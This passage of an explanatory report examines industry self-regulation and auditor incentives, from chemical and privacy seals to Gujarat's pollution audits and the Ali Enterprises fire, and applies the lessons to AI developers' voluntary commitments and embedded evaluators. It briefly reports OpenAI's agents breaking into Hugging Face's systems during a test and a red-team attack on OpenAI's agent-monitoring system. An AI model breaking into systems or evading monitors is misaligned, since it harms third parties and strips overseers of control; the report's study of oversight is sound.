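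The record on accidents is better. Over the same period, members' plants had an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Even the lower figure is a real benefit in an industry that wrote its code after Bhopal. This may be because accidents cost a company money and shut its plant, while steady emissions mostly harm people outside it. Companies would then have had their own reasons to adopt the safety practices, even though no one checked whether they did.

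The programme also seems to have helped with the problem that prompted it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the damage one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the firms set up their self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that a chemical association could help its members by changing public opinion, since they suffer mainly when the public thinks badly of them, whereas members of a fishing association suffer directly if they overfish.

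### Adding outside auditors

Critics had long asked for independent checks. By 2002, when Duke Chronicle (2002) reported on follow-up research by Lenox, the industry could reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. Certification of the whole management system followed in 2005, and every member had to have its first audit by the end of 2007, according to a conference draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and members had to renew the certificate every three years. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal government report, his research with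 Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

The reform created a natural test of outside auditing because only members had to undergo it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

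A statistically insignificant result does not prove that the effect was zero, especially for accidents, which are rare. But it is disappointing for a reform that many people expected to fix the programme. The most likely reason is that the auditors certified a management system, and the programme still had no standard for how clean a plant had to be. Auditors can hold a company only to what it has promised, and these companies had promised very little about emissions.

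King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. Joseph Rees credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also pass its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It had done so twice, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care faced nothing comparable. Antitrust law restricts how far competitors may punish one another, and any member could avoid a penalty by leaving the association.

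### A seal that untrustworthy websites wanted

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, which displayed them on their registration and payment pages. Microsoft and eBay had seals, and so did Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and to disguise itself as a printer driver when users tried to remove it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, asked whether such cases were exceptions. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman judged trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor visited websites automatically, registered at each with a new email address to count the resulting junk mail, and installed the software they offered to check for spyware. He compared about half a million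 popular sites and also examined a rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

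This can happen even if the certifier checks applicants. Suppose that 10% of safe firms and 30% of unsafe firms apply for a label, and the audit passes every safe applicant and catches half of the unsafe ones. Then 10% of safe firms and 15% of unsafe firms hold the label, and a buyer would do better to choose a firm without it. The audit would have to catch two-thirds of the unsafe applicants to make the label neutral.

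Edelman thought BBBOnLine did better because it examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. His data support this only weakly, because the result rests on three untrustworthy sites and was not statistically significant, and the estimate had the opposite sign among sites with forms or downloads. Stricter entry also left BBBOnLine with a backlog, and it issued only 631 privacy certificates in all before closing the programme to new applicants.

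TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion in a blog post. It called its process rigorous and said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the others had to change something first. But a rejection rate does not show whether the rejected sites were the dangerous ones. A better defence was that the seal covered privacy policies and set no limit on how much email a site could send. The policy of one certified site, Maxmoolah, allowed it to pass on addresses, and an address registered there received 485 emails a week. Some of the 50 sites may have kept every rule TRUSTe had, but users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

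The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy by Edelman's later measure also rose over time, from none of the 28 sites in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. He explains that such a label can survive because its first members are reputable companies and users learn slowly, so later members can benefit from the trust that the first ones earned. TRUSTe did little to stop them. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at any member site.

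### Promised checks that nobody made

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceiving consumers, accused TRUSTe of breaking its promise to recertify every member each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had misrepresented itself as a non-profit after becoming a for-profit company.

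TRUSTe replied that the skipped checks were less than 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year contracts, according to a press report reposted in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). Most of these clients had two-year contracts, and TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year. That makes the failure look more like a sales arrangement than a cover-up, but users could not tell from the seal which sites had gone two years without a check. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process.

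The case is awkward for regulators because in 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals, including TRUSTe's, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Fifteen years later it penalised TRUSTe for failing to carry out its own procedure.

A government label can be just as easy to obtain. Energy Star, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy run for efficient appliances, used to rely largely on manufacturers' own figures. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had covertly tested the scheme by inventing four companies and submitting 20 fictitious products. Energy Star certified 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol, and rejected two. Real businesses found two of the fake companies on Energy Star's list of partners and contacted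 them to buy their products.

The test showed that applicants could get the label with little scrutiny, but not how many real appliances fell short of the standard. From 2011 the EPA required manufacturers to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and reviewed by an independent certification body before using the label. This requirement was stricter than the one Responsible Care introduced in its reform, because a laboratory measures a refrigerator's electricity use and compares it with a fixed limit.

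### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have so far mostly made promises that they interpret and report on themselves. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. They agreed to test models for dangers before release and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set out the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

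Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 White House signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may have good security it hadn't disclosed. Even so, anyone relying on the commitment can't tell whether such a company is keeping it.

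Anthropic went further in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with weaker protections would set the pace.

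This is the free-rider problem as seen by the firm that complies. A developer that pauses bears the whole cost, while its competitors share any gain in public safety and can also take its customers. The argument may well be right, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged its own compliance and could change the rule when it became expensive, so outsiders who had counted on a pause had no say. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the text openly, whereas keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it would have misled people for longer.

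On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Edelman's test suggests that if the careful and the careless companies have all signed the Accord, a signature cannot help anyone tell them apart. The Accord is then useful only if it changes what the signatories do. Its most promising part is the external auditor, though external auditing had no measurable effect at Responsible Care, where auditors checked management systems. Auditing internal controls could also have no measurable effect unless the controls set a level of capability at which the company must hold a model back.

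The nuclear comparison is partly encouraging. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so they can watch one another closely, as INPO's members did. But they compete far harder than the nuclear operators, and the Accord gives no regulator the power to act on a bad report. Developers that did not sign can also benefit from a calmer public mood without taking on any of the burdens.

### Whether promises become law

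Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of this and still argue that the commitments are worth having, because they establish what a responsible company does and legislators later make it compulsory for everyone, including free riders. For example, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do.

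Responsible Care offers some support for this. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites an estimate that US laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. By then, companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme because it required little that the law did not. But the programme may not have caused the laws. Bhopal frightened legislators as well as chemical companies, and legislators might have acted sooner if the industry had not had a code to point to. That is a serious possibility, given the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict rules, and the FTC's decision in 1999 to rely on privacy seals.

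The defence works best for promises precise enough to copy into a statute. A legislature can require a company to publish a framework or to let an outside laboratory run a named test, and a court can decide whether the company complied. A promise to have "adequate" safeguards leaves the legislature with the hardest part, which is deciding what "adequate" means.

A precise promise can also have legal force without a new law. The FTC did not need a privacy statute to bring its case against TRUSTe. According to the FTC, TRUSTe had stated that participants would be recertified every year, and its failure to do this made the statement false or misleading. An AI developer might face a similar case if it told customers that an outside auditor tested every model before release and then skipped a test. A promise only to take safety seriously would be much harder to prove false.

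## Choosing and paying the auditor

An outside auditor makes a firm's promise more credible only if the auditor would report a breach. Auditors have less incentive to do so when the firm they audit pays them, because a firm that dislikes an honest report can hire a different auditor next time.

### When an honest report pays

Consider an auditor who has found a serious breach and cares only about money. Reporting the breach loses the client. Concealing it keeps the client, but someone may find out later. The honest report pays better if

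chance of exposure × loss from exposure > value of keeping the client

If reporting a breach would lose the auditor $100,000 in future fees from the client, and being caught concealing it would cost $1 million in lost business, damages and fines, the auditor is better off financially reporting it only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. At 5%, the auditor expects to lose $50,000 by concealing the breach and $100,000 by reporting it.

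A 5% chance of exposure is plausible, because a false pass often comes to light only after an accident. If the concealed fault has a 10% chance of causing an accident, and investigators re-examine the audit after half of all accidents, the chance of exposure is 5%. The auditor then has a reason to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $2 million. A small audit firm may not have that much to lose. A firm worth $400,000 can lose at most $400,000, so it has a reason to be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 25%, however large the damages are.

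Some clients stay with an auditor who criticises them. If only three in ten would leave over a bad report, honesty costs the auditor $30,000 on average, and the threshold falls to 3%. The pressure on an auditor therefore depends on both the size of the fee and how easily the client can find a more lenient auditor.

Auditors can be biased without intending to be. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor might sincerely give the client the benefit of the doubt in every borderline case.

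### Reputation as a safeguard

Defenders of the auditee-pays model usually argue that auditors sell credibility. Buyers would ignore a certificate from a firm known to pass everyone, so a large firm would be foolish to risk losing hundreds of clients to keep one. A firm can lose them all, as Arthur Andersen did after its client Enron collapsed.

This defence requires relying parties to find out which auditors are lenient and stop trusting them. But relying parties usually see only the certificate, which looks the same whoever issued it. The harm may come years later, when the person who signed has moved to another job. The audited firm also chooses the auditor, and Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor can win business by building a reputation for leniency. The auditor benefits most if only its clients know about that reputation.

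Credit rating agencies had reputations to protect, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that client business still affected their judgements. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring complex debt products judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

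### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Brazilian law required an outside engineering firm to declare such dams stable, but Vale chose and paid the firm.

According to Brazilian prosecutors, the consultancy Tractebel refused to sign a stability declaration for the dam in 2018, and Vale replaced it with the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable even though its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly starts to flow. At a factor of 1, a dam is only just strong enough for its load, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

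In May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, wrote to colleagues that strictly speaking they could not sign, and that Vale would, as always, press them on whether they would. He later told police that when a Vale manager asked whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, he took the question as pressure to sign or lose the contract.

In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. After a dispute over jurisdiction, the case restarted in the federal courts in 2023. In March 2024 a federal appeals court dropped Vale's former chief executive from the case. More than five years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone. Both companies have denied criminal responsibility.

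If the prosecutors are right about Tractebel, one auditor resisted the pressure, but it made no difference because a firm that chooses its own auditor needs to find only one that will sign. If five auditors are qualified and each has an 80% chance of refusing, a firm that can try all five has a 67% chance of getting a signature (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). A scheme can make refusals matter by requiring firms to disclose every auditor they have approached or dismissed. The second auditor, and whoever relies on the certificate, would then know that the first had refused.

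### Garages that compete for drivers

Evidence from vehicle testing suggests that competition makes this problem worse. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage carries out their vehicle's mandatory emissions test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of vehicles. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed.

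The study is observational, so differences between neighbourhoods may explain part of the pattern. But the loss of customers fits the incentive condition well. A driver with ten garages nearby can easily go elsewhere after a failed test, so a garage there loses more business by testing honestly.

The researchers argue that the effect is especially strong when garages can't compete on price. Fixing certifiers' fees may therefore not remove the temptation to cut corners. If SAI fixed the daily rate for SA8000 audits as well as their length, but firms still chose their certifier, leniency would be one of the few ways left for certifiers to compete.

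### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when a firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

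The scheme had strict rules on paper. Each audit team needed suitable degrees, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

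The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the backchecks.
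- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the backchecks found that 59% were above it. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, apparently because a reading just under it looked believable and attracted little attention.

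| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors evidently still invented readings, since 39% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of those from backchecks.

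Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more violations under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors joining it. The pollution they reported was 0.13 standard deviations higher than under the old system. For organic waste in water, that is about 27 milligrams per litre, almost as much as the legal limit of 30. An auditor's honesty evidently depends partly on who is paying, so a certification body's good record with one kind of client is a poor guide to its conduct with another.

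About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system had average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it had less reason to act.

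A few very high readings in the comparison group also contributed to the estimated fall in pollution. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because they came from plants with poor records whose other samples were also far above average. The effect on auditors' honesty is therefore better established than the size of the effect on pollution.

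### Which part of the reform mattered

The reform changed every term in the incentive condition. Under random assignment, a plant could no longer rehire a lenient auditor, so auditors gained less future business by pleasing the plant. The backchecks raised the chance of exposure. Higher pay gave auditors more to lose if the regulator excluded them, and in the second year inaccurate readings also cost them money directly.

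The experiment cannot separate the effects of each part of the new system, because every plant in it got all of them. Only the accuracy bonus was introduced separately. Reported pollution had been falling in these plants, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, though something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately on plants under the old system after a recent backcheck, apparently because they realised checks could happen there too.

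Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. Backchecks or central payment would do little if plants could go on choosing auditors known to be lenient. An assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fixed fee didn't cover their cost.

### What this means for voluntary schemes

Gujarat's audits are compulsory, as were the checks at Brumadinho and in New York. The findings on auditors' behaviour probably carry over to voluntary schemes, but the fall in pollution may not. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and about 10% of the plants had been disconnected at least once in the year before the experiment. A firm in a voluntary scheme can leave if it receives an honest bad report. Better auditing might then remove the worst firms from the scheme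 without making them safer. That would still help buyers, because fewer certified firms would be unsafe, but it would not help the workers or neighbours of the firms that left.

Firms may also refuse to join a scheme that assigns auditors, or choose a rival label that lets them pick their own. Even in Gujarat, where the law required an audit, about 30% of the plants submitted no report in a given year, though some of them were exempt or had closed. A voluntary scheme could probably assign auditors only if its label were valuable or large customers insisted on it.

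### How AI evaluators are chosen and paid

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known independent organisations that test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They publish reports rather than issue certificates, but the firm they examine still decides whether to give them access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the outside evaluation of AI models as of January 2026. A developer and an evaluator usually negotiated a confidential contract covering what the evaluator could see and publish. Evaluators rarely got access more than a few weeks before a model's release, and some had only days. Their funding generally came from a mix of philanthropy and payments by AI companies. They were also much smaller than the companies they assessed. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20.

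According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation takes no compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Forgoing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it can't study unreleased models if they shut it out. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to protect such access.

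There is little public sign that METR has done so. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its assessment had changed. A record of published criticism is reassuring, but it is incomplete evidence of independence because readers can't see any criticism that an evaluator left out.

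An honest evaluator can also miss a problem because the developer hasn't provided enough time or information. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit investigated. They spent six days at OpenAI in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

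### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee level" access. Neither these pledges nor the White House Accord later that month settled who would choose and pay the evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. This is the auditee-pays model with an extra conflict of interest, because a harsh report could damage the wider partnership as well as the evaluation contract. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have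 no other significant business with the developers they assess.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk researchers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the middle level can publish without Anthropic's permission, but those in the lowest, such as the biological-risk organisation SecureBio, need its approval, according to El Badil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Readers of an "independent evaluation" of Anthropic therefore need to know the evaluator's level.

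OpenAI's programme began with a dispute over the dismissal of three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would hinder evaluators whatever the reason for the dismissals, because they depend on employees to tell them where to look.

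On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They are narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
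|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Records | Roughly what an internal risk researcher sees, except customer data, protected legal exchanges and, in most cases, model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Employees | The company encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
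| Publication | No company veto, with redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reporting objections | METR may say publicly that redactions are excessive | Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

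In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

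The criticism of the access seems fair, because a developer that selects the records and witnesses can steer an honest evaluator away from a problem. But the programme lets outsiders see unreleased models that they otherwise could not, and Mowshowitz calls the chosen evaluators credible. METR can set its own priorities within its assignment, which covers bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training where a model learns from rewards).

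Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it as an audit. The difference between consulting and auditing is easy to miss because OpenAI presents all four agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

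Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that an AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank has no legal power to remove its examiners.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay the auditor, but they don't recommend any yet because the evidence is thin. Several of the researchers work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have direct experience of the problem but also an interest in how evaluators are paid.

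Insurers could pay the auditor. An insurer that must cover a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, and Brundage and colleagues consider insurers a natural fit for this role. But this incentive applies only to harms the policy covers. A disaster far larger than the policy's limit costs the insurer no more than one that just reaches it, so the insurer has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst cases.

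Business customers in sensitive fields such as medicine could pay the auditor instead, which would put those who rely on the audit in charge of it. But each customer would be tempted to wait for another to pay, unless a large group of them shared the cost.

A levy on all developers could fund evaluators through an industry body or a regulator. This option is the closest to the Gujarat system. But if developers control the body that distributes the money, they can still collectively influence their evaluators, and no developer gains from a reputation for funding harsh ones. A regulator avoids that problem but needs legal authority to collect the levy.

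Even if a levy pays for evaluations, a developer that can choose its evaluator can still pick the most lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between developers and evaluators.

Fully random assignment would be hard because there are so few qualified evaluators, and some specialise in a single risk. A scheme could instead keep a short list for each type of test and draw one name at random for every major model. The developer could object only on the grounds of a declared conflict of interest. Backchecks would be easier to arrange. The developer would keep a copy of the tested model, and a second team with the same access would repeat a random fifth of the tests. AI test results depend heavily on method, so the two teams would need to agree beforehand how large a difference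 counts as an error. The fee would also have to cover both teams' work and computing time, or the scheme would repeat the mistake of Gujarat's old system, in which auditors charged less than the required measurements cost.

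## Inspecting the site

An auditor with every reason to be honest can still miss a danger, because managers control much of what the auditor sees, reads and hears during a visit. In some of the worst cases, though, the danger was in plain view or a simple test would have revealed it.

### How an audit proceeds

Social audits check working conditions and food-safety audits check hygiene, but the routine is much the same. The auditor usually agrees a date with the site, spends between a few hours and a few days there, and works through a checklist. *Liability of Social Auditors in the Textile Industry* (Terwindt and Saage-Maass, 2016) describes the steps in a clothing factory. The auditors review records of wages and hours, walk through the building to look at exits, ventilation and safety equipment, and interview managers and some workers to check whether the records are accurate. Their report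 generally leads to a plan for correcting the faults and a follow-up visit. Food auditors typically turn the checklist into a score.

With a week's notice of an inspection, a manager can unlock the fire doors, clean the floor and tell workers what to say, but can't add a missing staircase. An announced visit is therefore a poor test of anything a site can change quickly, though it should still catch faults in the building itself.

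Managers can also fake records. The Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories for clothing brands, found false wage records at 40% of suppliers, according to Terwindt and Saage-Maass. Interviews are supposed to expose this, but workers may be afraid to talk on the premises. Suppose one worker in twenty would tell an auditor the truth at work. An auditor who interviewed 20 workers chosen at random would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of hearing the truth from at least one, but the chance may be close to zero if managers choose the workers.

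Even when the auditor finds a serious fault, the score can hide it. On a checklist of 200 equally weighted items, a plant that fails only one gets 99.5%, whether that item is disinfecting its wash water or labelling its mops. Some schemes avoid this by automatically failing any plant that misses certain items, but someone has to decide beforehand which faults could kill people.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

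Ali Enterprises, the Karachi factory that burned down while holding an SA8000 certificate, employed about 2,000 people and mainly made jeans for the German retailer KiK. Its many earlier inspections included four audits that the company UL carried out for KiK between 2007 and 2011. Only the 2007 report said that the factory fell short on fire safety. Another certification programme had approved the factory, but that approval lapsed in late 2011.

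For SA8000, the owners hired RINA, an Italian certification body founded in 1861 to inspect ships. RINA subcontracted the audit to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA. SAAS, which accredits certifiers for SA8000, had accredited RINA but not RI&CA, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. Records seen by the press put RI&CA's inspection between 25 June and 5 July 2012. RINA's technical committee approved the report on 3 August, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August, the date given in Social Accountability International's *Q & A*. (Some accounts say 21 August.)

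RINA's own staff never visited the factory, according to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). Industry officials told the newspaper that RINA supervised its Pakistani partner, RI&CA, by telephone and at meetings in the Middle East. RINA said that it held periodic internal audits and meetings with RI&CA's owner, but would not say where or when.

Sources also disagree about whether RI&CA visited the factory. Its owner, Adnan ul Hasan, told the newspaper that his firm had not handled Ali Enterprises and that he had never seen the factory. The police, RINA and the factory's lawyers all contradicted him. But the organisations that later filed a complaint against RINA also alleged that RI&CA had never visited, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OECD complaint against Italian auditor RINA*. The certificate may therefore have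 been based on an audit for which nobody entered the building.

SAI and its accreditation division had reasons to look closely at RI&CA before the fire. RI&CA's inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012, about five times the annual rate of Bureau Veritas, which had awarded 46 over a period twice as long. Vic Thorpe, who led a team that checked inspectors' work in Pakistan, told SAI that this worried him. The accreditation division increased its oversight but did nothing more.

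Pakistan's government also gave factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. This added to the financial incentive that certification bodies already had to pass the factories that paid them. In 2011 SAI advised the three certification bodies working in the country to stop accepting this money unless they could show they remained impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's partner carried on.

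Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, visited the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering it as a supplier. He told The New York Times that he had found a locked fire exit every time. On the last visit, managers showed him forms on which workers had supposedly confirmed that they had received evacuation training. When he interviewed those workers, they said they had received no training and signed nothing.

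Shaikh said that when he raised the problems, the owners told him they were SA8000-certified and said, "Whether you pass us or fail us, that's your issue." If he remembered the conversation correctly and it took place in July, the owners were relying on a certificate that RINA had not yet issued.

### The fire and the death toll

The fire broke out at about 6 p.m. on 11 September 2012 among rolls of denim in a storage area. The factory had no fire alarms. A wooden mezzanine, which the owners had built illegally, burned quickly and blocked the stairs. According to a federal report that Clean Clothes Campaign summarises, both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Metal grilles covered the windows, and a stitching supervisor said managers had fitted them to stop theft. The fire brigade took at least 75 minutes to arrive.

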